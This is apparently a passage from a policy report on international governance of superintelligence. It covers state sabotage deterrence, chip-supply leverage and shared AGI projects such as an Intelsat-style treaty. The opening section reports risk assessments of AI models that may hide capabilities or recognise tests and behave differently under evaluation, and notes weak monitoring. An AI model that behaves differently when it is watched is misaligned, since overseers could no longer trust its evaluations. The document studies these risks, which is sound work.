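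Studying existing models closely has not settled the matter. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. This rating rests on a chain of qualitative judgements, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. An error in one judgement could undermine the rest. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

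METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

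The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing.

If limited ability is the main reason today's models are safe, that reason will disappear as they improve. A low risk rating for the models of July 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about the risk from superintelligence. Even the ratings for existing models have been hard to defend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the misalignment risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In the August 2026 report, the rating was "low", though the two reports differ in scope. Between those reports, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated AI research.

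Washington and Beijing are therefore unlikely to agree on the risk from an AI that does not exist yet, but RAND's model assumes that they do. Suppose *L* is 20, and Washington puts the risk of disaster at 10% while Beijing puts it at 50%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it can expect 10 from holding back and 30 from racing, so it races too, even though it thinks the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Evidence of danger that persuaded only the more cautious government would change nothing, because the other would still race.

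## Could other countries restrain the leader by threats or by withholding supplies?

Besides racing or hoping for an agreement, a country that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to wreck it or could cut off something it needs. The United States and Israel have used sabotage, air strikes and sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme, and since 2025 strategists have debated whether such methods would work against AI.

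### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. Other powers would therefore disable the project early, and a government that expected this would have little reason to begin. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

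The response would escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff would arise largely by itself, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. But governments would have to keep it stable by telling each other what they would attack, building data centres away from towns, and accepting some inspection.

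MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM states threaten to attack first rather than to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and that a doctrine built on first strikes gives up that source of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics should judge MAIM on its own terms, because it does not require anyone's weapons to survive a first strike and can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

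That answers some of the objections, but a threat of sabotage still needs a line that both sides can see, a believable willingness to act, an attack that works, and a way to stop the fighting afterwards.

### A line that is hard to see

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI on their own. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

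AI companies will probably automate their research gradually, with no particular day on which it becomes "fully automated". If people do a little less of the research every month, a foreign intelligence service will struggle to tell when that point has been reached. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because a country that advances in small steps never gives its rival an obvious moment to strike.

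Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would give countries the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. A country cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it.

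Spies could also watch the wrong things. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm may leave no trace outside the laboratory. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, though the company had done little to hide its work. A false alarm would be just as dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack.

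Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even when it is vague about what would trigger it. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a country that attacks a power grid knows it has done something hostile, while an AI company that trains a better coding model is continuing its usual work and may not know that a foreign government now considers this an act of war.

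### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Suppose China believes that an American project has a 50% chance of ending in American domination, and that an attack would cut that chance to 25%. If a major war would be as bad for China as domination, attacking makes sense only if it raises the risk of war by less than 25 percentage points. If China puts the chance of domination at 10%, and an attack would still halve it, the limit falls to 5 points. The threat is therefore believable only from a government that takes the dominance doctrine seriously, and Beijing did not appear to do so in 2025.

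The risk of war could easily exceed either limit. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on an American data centre would be more serious, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to the risk of war. The United States could also make its warnings more explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear US posture on AI theft and sabotage a significant strategic gap, and proposes committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions. Such commitments would be meant to deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

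Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection to the threat's credibility. As Mazarr later summarized it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. They also observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks every day, and would need no new doctrine to target AI companies. This is persuasive for the lower steps of the ladder, but those are also the steps least likely to stop a determined project.

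### Would sabotage stop the project?

Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can often return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis thinks attacks on hardware would also fall short. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and is often cited as a triumph of sabotage, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

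Delaying the leader may be enough for some purposes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts an attack as effective if it sets American AI back by at least six months. If the American lead is four to nine months, such a delay could let China catch up or even pull ahead, provided China kept working. If each country delayed the other by six months, the gap would stay the same, but both would have extra time they could use for safety research.

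Even sabotage that worked perfectly might not deter a country. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country loses roughly the same thing whether it gives up its project or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country trying anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that threats aimed at automated research in particular could push it towards safer methods. The objection is still serious, and to overcome it the attacker would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, such as the rest of the economy. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably work only with such threats, and that they would make it much more dangerous.

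Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only deterrent left. Good security against thieves and criminals also protects against these milder kinds of sabotage, so improving it would weaken the deterrent. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, though few companies would welcome that advice.

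### The danger of a preventive war

Under MAIM, each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, knowing the other might be about to attack. Rehman and colleagues fear this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a government convinced that its rival was about to dominate the world would consider attacking whether or not anyone had written a doctrine. But official threats could make attacks seem normal and could convince a cautious rival to hide its work.

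*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and finds that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In discussions of MAIM, the attacker is usually the follower, but the leader has better AI to attack with and a lead to protect.

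In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes another of their findings, that attacks are most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. Clark warns that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may be necessary for good policy but may also make them readier to fight. MAIM has the same problem, because it cannot deter leaders until they hold the beliefs most likely to lead to war.

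Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but breaking the argument into steps is useful because three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to all happen. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

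Such a conflict could most easily begin over Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion would cut off American developers' main supply of chips without attacking American territory. China claims the island and has other reasons to want it, which makes the threat more credible than one against a data centre in Texas. These reasons also make China's motive harder to judge, and Washington might see a move on Taiwan as the start of an attack on American AI. Delaney points out that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on data centres would seem much less outlandish.

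Some RAND researchers would rather remove the incentive to attack. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while dispersing and protecting their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI development resilient to attack. This approach would probably reduce the risk of war if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly. But it would also mean that other countries could no longer restrain the leader by threatening sabotage.

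### Who could cut off the leader's chips?

Withholding supplies is less violent, and the AI industry is unusually vulnerable to it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each internationally controlled good in the nuclear industry.

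To make an advanced AI chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. A lithography machine then prints the circuit with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. The factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, repeats the process many times with different patterns, then joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory, most of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Some of the equipment contains magnets or other parts made with a group of metals called rare earths. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals.

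The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon it would bite | Likely cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | A year or more for machines, months for servicing | Loss of American components that ASML needs |
| Japan | Photoresist, other materials and chipmaking tools | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Lost customers and a dispute with its military protector |
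| South Korea | Fast memory | Weeks to months | Lost sales to the American company Micron, and the same military risk |
| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | Weeks to months | Most of TSMC's income, and perhaps American help against China |
| China | Refined rare earths and magnets | Weeks to months in exposed factories | Tariffs, counter-embargoes and new foreign refineries |

The Netherlands appears to have the most leverage, since no other company can replace ASML. But most of the machines that make American companies' chips are in Taiwan, so to hurt Nvidia or Google, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying TSMC. That would also hurt Apple, European carmakers and almost everyone else who buys advanced chips. The US government could retaliate quickly, because ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California. American companies also dominate chip design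 software and several kinds of chipmaking tools.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan might not survive a serious quarrel with Washington. If they imposed an embargo, an American president could threaten within hours to reconsider protecting them, long before any data centre ran short of chips.

China has shown that withholding supplies can work against the United States. In April 2025, during a trade war, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for several days. The United States later lifted its recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal that resumed magnet exports. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, some of them aimed at advanced chips, then suspended them for a year after Trump and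 Xi met.

This was real leverage, but China used it to win trade concessions. Persuading a government to relax a restriction is far easier than persuading it to give up a technology it thinks may decide the future. Embargoes also become less effective with use. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean factories kept running, the government paid for domestic alternatives, and Japan dropped the last of the restrictions in 2023.

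An embargo would also do nothing to chips already in use. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and the rest of the world cuts off all new supplies. After one year the leader has half the chips it would have had otherwise. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, better algorithms make up for that loss in less than five months. The actual delay would be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, but a total embargo might still delay the leader by only months in its first year. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone might be over within that year.

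Supply leverage therefore works best early, but that is also when the danger is still hypothetical and suppliers have the least reason to accept the losses from an embargo. Abecassis suggests triggering deterrence earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, since both are much easier to observe than automated research. Belfield would use chips as a reward, allowing only countries with certified safety rules to import the best ones. Belfield acknowledges that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and that the case for them weakens if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Both ideas would be powerful if the United States helped enforce them, but if it were the target, they would face all the difficulties of a Dutch or Taiwanese embargo.

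The suppliers have already used much of their leverage against China. ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there. Stopping repairs to the older machines in Chinese factories would hurt China further, but it would also give China more reason to replace those machines and to restrict rare earth exports again.

### A coalition of middle powers

One government can cut off the leader's supply of the scarcest goods if only its own companies make them. But countries such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union could be bolder if they acted together, because they could share the cost of retaliation. For example, the rest of the group could buy the machines that ASML could no longer sell, or compensate South Korea for lost memory sales.

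The same concentration makes the coalition fragile. The leader would need to win over only a few governments, and it could offer each something different, such as a trade deal, a military guarantee, or early access to its best models. The remaining members would then bear the losses from an embargo that no longer worked.

Past retaliation against single countries shows why sharing the losses from an embargo would matter. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple, inexpensive chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers soon ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order after about seven weeks. An embargo over superintelligence would invite much heavier retaliation than this dispute over basic car chips.

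A coalition could also threaten to build a rival project. Its members together produce more than $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States. Matching the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026 would take about 2% of that output, comparable to what many members spend on defence, so they could afford to compete if they considered AI as important as defence. They also have people with the skills to build it. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, although many of its staff would presumably prefer to keep working for Google.

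Time is the bigger problem. Airbus, Europe's most successful joint industrial project, began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A coalition that started far behind in AI would need to catch up in a few years, while buying processors from American designers until it had good ones of its own. Until it caught up, its threat to overtake the leader would not be credible. The coalition would also be another competitor in the race, and most formal models of AI races predict that more competitors mean less caution.

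The coalition could apply pressure more quickly by restricting access to its markets. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide sales, and a group of rich countries could go further and ban the models of any company that refused inspection. A ban would hurt developers because they pay for chips partly with income from customers. But a company could withdraw from those markets and keep training at home. If it were close to superintelligence and had enough money, it might not want outside customers for its best model.

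Such a coalition could restrain smaller developers, which need foreign chips and customers and have no superpower to protect them. It could do little more to China than existing restrictions do. Against the United States, it could delay the leading companies and make their work more expensive, but it could not force them to stop if the US government was determined to continue. If the government was undecided, the coalition could offer steady supplies and open markets in exchange for inspections or a share of control over the technology. It would have the most to offer while the leader still needed new chips every year.

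## What would a shared international AI project look like?

A coalition that negotiated a share of control over AI would need an institution to exercise that control. The most ambitious option is a shared project, an organisation that several governments own and oversee and that develops advanced AI for them. Nobody has built one. The closest precedent involving a comparably dangerous technology came in 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to hand much of the nuclear industry to an international authority.

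### The plan to internationalise the atom

The offer began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, from March 1946, started from the view that inspection alone could not control atomic energy. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the dangerous parts of the industry outright. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, it would have run every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made bomb material, along with its own reactors and research centres. Countries could still have had nuclear power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. (This later proved impossible.)

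The authority would have spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would have too large a head start. Some AI proposals would spread data centres across countries for much the same reason.

The report relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it, but Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His version left mining and refining to private companies, threatened violators with swift punishment, and removed the veto that the great powers held in the UN Security Council. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).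 Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The two governments could not agree on which side should make concessions first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, so the Americans would have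 had to disarm before they had any good reason to trust the Soviets.

Inspection was just as hard. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and American bombers could then have destroyed them. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country anyway.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it difficult to compromise.

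Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb, many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case. The disputes over sequence and inspection still matter, though, because they came more from the American and Soviet positions than from the personalities involved, and the United States and China would face both.

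Analysts disagree about how far the comparison with AI holds. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that AI might suit nuclear-style governance if it is very dangerous, takes great resources to build, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier AI now meets the second condition and largely meets the third because it depends on data centres. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees, so a government has no natural point at which to stop. Another difference is that the US government owned what it was offering in 1946, while today it would first have to get the technology from private companies.

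### Laboratories and partnerships

One popular model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 because accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. In 2024 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a "CERN for AI", in which many countries and companies would pool resources in one civilian effort to develop AI safely and in the world's interest. The plan's appeal is that if most of the countries and companies able to build frontier AI joined, few would be left to race against.

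Belfield accepts that the costs of AI are growing in the same way but thinks CERN is a poor political model for a shared AI project. Rival states can share a particle accelerator because it has little military value, and stealing its data would not give one state power over another. CERN also gives each member state one vote in its council, and the United States would probably not accept the same vote as Portugal over such a powerful technology. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

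*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a stricter design. Governments would first prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years. They would then create a multinational laboratory with the exclusive right to work on AI more powerful than a set limit. This would do the most to end racing if every capable country accepted the prohibition. If one refused, the laboratory would become another competitor, probably slower than the others.

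Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. In a pilot, the partners would buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster and train one model. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to the partnership. Private training would not be banned, but private developers would have to join the partnership or work with older chips. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

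The allies would have little formal power in this partnership. Washington would consult them and then decide, and an ally that disliked the result could complain or leave. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments pay part of the cost and receive different levels of access. That programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's rankings, but the feasibility ranking seems right, since several private projects already exist.

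### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat resembles an AGI project more closely than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because satellites were a mostly commercial technology that also mattered strategically.

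The United States could have built the communications satellites without partners. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race overall but well ahead in this technology, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would win friends in poorer countries. Left alone, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network for the rich countries, where most of the calls were. So in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to work with other nations on a global system.

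The United States kept the talks small. It avoided the UN, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country, and negotiated with Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans, who acted as a bloc. They signed a temporary agreement in August 1964, two years after the law passed. The first satellite was launched the following April, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

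Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% at first, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and some other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

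The Americans got this early control by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%, however much the US used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up regional networks. Those networks, and later fibre-optic cables, took away much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatised it in 2001, when the Cold War was over and Washington had less use for it.

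Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share control of the technology, but weaker evidence that it would later accept a smaller share of control over AGI. The United States expected its lead in satellites to fade, so it was giving up influence it thought it would lose anyway. It had also already made the early decisions it cared about most, such as which kind of satellite to use. If an intelligence explosion made its lead in AI grow, it would have much less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this difference. They also note that armed forces built their own satellites, which let governments keep their most sensitive technology out of Intelsat. Separating military AI from civilian AI would be far harder if both ran on the same general model.

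### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 MacAskill drew on this history for a detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The project would develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any skill level.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip supply. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy shares later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

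MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which seems at odds with the plan's aim of reducing risk. He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could stop for months at a time during an intelligence explosion, when it could also use AI systems to do safety research. He would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control.

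Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That limit is about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The project could change the limit, and would need to lower it often if algorithms kept improving at their present pace.

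A country that kept to the limit without joining would be "in good standing" and would receive some shares, access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, and the members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, the temporary treaty could still be in force years after superintelligence arrives.

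Two technical safeguards would protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that at least six founders would be needed to unlock them.

MacAskill suggests protecting the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits the key that unlocks them among the founders. The key is a very large number. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and find the key. Five founders who conspired would learn nothing about it, because every possible key would still fit some curve through their points.

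The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who builds | Who owns | Who decides | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report (1946) | A UN authority | The authority | The UN | No country |
| CERN for AI | A joint civilian effort | The participants | Not settled; CERN gives each state one vote | Possibly rivals of the United States |
| *A Narrow Path* | One multinational laboratory | Member states | An international body | Everyone else, from AI above the limit |
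| Belfield's allied partnership | Companies, at American sites | The United States, allies and companies | The US government, after consulting allies | China and other adversaries |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Countries and investors | Countries, mostly by share | Countries that keep training frontier models |

### Counting the votes

The United States would receive 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals could not vote.

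Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These would include which company to hire, what limits to place on the values that developers give the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, and which countries are in good standing.

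The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. All nine founders together would have 67%, so they could act without anyone else if they agreed. If the other eight held equal stakes, losing one would leave the group with about 65%, and it would need outside support. The United States would also need the consent of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could stop a major decision, even though they might own only a few percent of the project.

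The eight would probably not divide their 15 points equally. If they split them by the size of their economies, the Netherlands would have roughly 0.9 and New Zealand 0.2. Both would fall short of the 1% of investment that MacAskill requires for a seat on the board of governors, although the Netherlands is a founder because nobody can make advanced chips without its machines. The founders would have to fix this before signing.

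A bigger problem is that 23% of the shares might have no votes for some time, because the project had not sold them yet or because companies had bought them. If the project counted only voting shares, the American position would be much stronger.

| Of the 23 points for sale, countries hold | US share of votes | All nine founders | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 52% | 67% | 14.7 |
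| Half | 58.8% | 75.7% | 7 |
| None | 67.5% | 87% | 0 |

On this way of counting, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points. It would therefore start with a supermajority, when the project was choosing a company and setting its first rules. The need for six founders would then be the only check on it. MacAskill's summary includes that check, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, and it could give Washington control of the whole project. The treaty should state both tests and count unsold shares in the total.

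Under the full rules, the United States could on its own set budgets and run day-to-day research, but not deploy a model, publish its weights or loosen the limits on its values. It is less clear whether the United States could start a huge training run or use a new model for AI research inside the project. Neither is on the list of major decisions, although the members would have to agree on a general safety policy by supermajority. These two decisions may be the most important ones during an intelligence explosion, so the other founders would be wise to ask for a say in them.

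### Would China join?

China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as one. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping to make Chinese membership easier, and suggests that Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some other international bodies. Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, would therefore have no founder's vote.

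A Chinese government would find little to like in these terms. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale and every country in good standing sided with it, together they would have 33% of the votes, a third of a point too few to stop the nine founders. The founders could also decide that China was no longer in good standing. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn warned Moscow in 1946 that an international atomic authority would probably be American in practice. Chinese officials could say the same of Intelsat for AGI with better reason, since its written terms would give the United States a majority of the votes.

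A shared project would also raise the old dispute over who makes concessions first. China would have to stop its frontier training at the start, but the promised share of profits and respect for its sovereignty would matter most after the project had built AGI. By then, China would have no comparable AI with which to enforce those promises.

If China stayed out, the project might not get the monopoly it needs. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, partly because Soviet technology lagged and most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic. China, by contrast, is only months behind in AI. MacAskill concedes that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers a coalition of democracies because he thinks it is more feasible and because a UN project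 would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments. That choice is reasonable if the main danger is an American dictatorship, but it would do much less to reduce the danger of a race with China, and could increase it by uniting China's competitors in a better-funded project.

### Could the United States take it over?

A host country has kept the results of a shared project before. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An American president might do the same with AGI in data centres on American soil.

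Split weights would make this harder, but the chips have to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Whoever controlled the building could try to copy the weights at that moment, and their success would depend on how good the security inside the chips was. The United States could also train the model again, using what the contracted company's staff knew. With half of the project's chips, this would take about twice as long as the first time. The safeguards would therefore give the other founders some valuable months to respond, but they could not make a seizure impossible.

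The shutdown switches have a different weakness. If any one founder could use them, New Zealand could halt the whole project on its own, and so could a foreign spy who got hold of one switch. If several founders had to agree, the United States might act before they agreed. MacAskill admits in the notes to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, that Washington might plausibly refuse the switches altogether. He offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Washington would find this easier to accept, but the other founders could not stop the American half of the chips.

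Each additional country also gives spies another place to steal the model from. The Manhattan Project's most damaging spy, Klaus Fuchs, came with the British team. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader suggested that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. The reply was that membership could be small, that members could share some information without sharing the weights, and that member countries would have less reason to build or publish their own models. This approach works best with governments that already guard American secrets, which is a good argument for starting with the Five Eyes and a reason to be cautious about selling membership to other countries.

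### One project instead of several

Merging the frontier developers would remove the competition that now keeps any one of them from getting too far ahead. Belfield describes the merger as going from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. If the people in charge misused the AI, or wrongly believed it was safe, there would be no equally capable rival to expose the mistake.

MacAskill answers that several democratic governments would each fear domination by the others and would insist on checks. He argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a coalition is safer than relying on one leader. The treaty would also forbid the developers to make the AI loyal to any single country or person. These are real advantages over a project run by the US government alone. The case for a shared project over several regulated companies is weaker, and MacAskill lists the concentration of power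 among his main hesitations.

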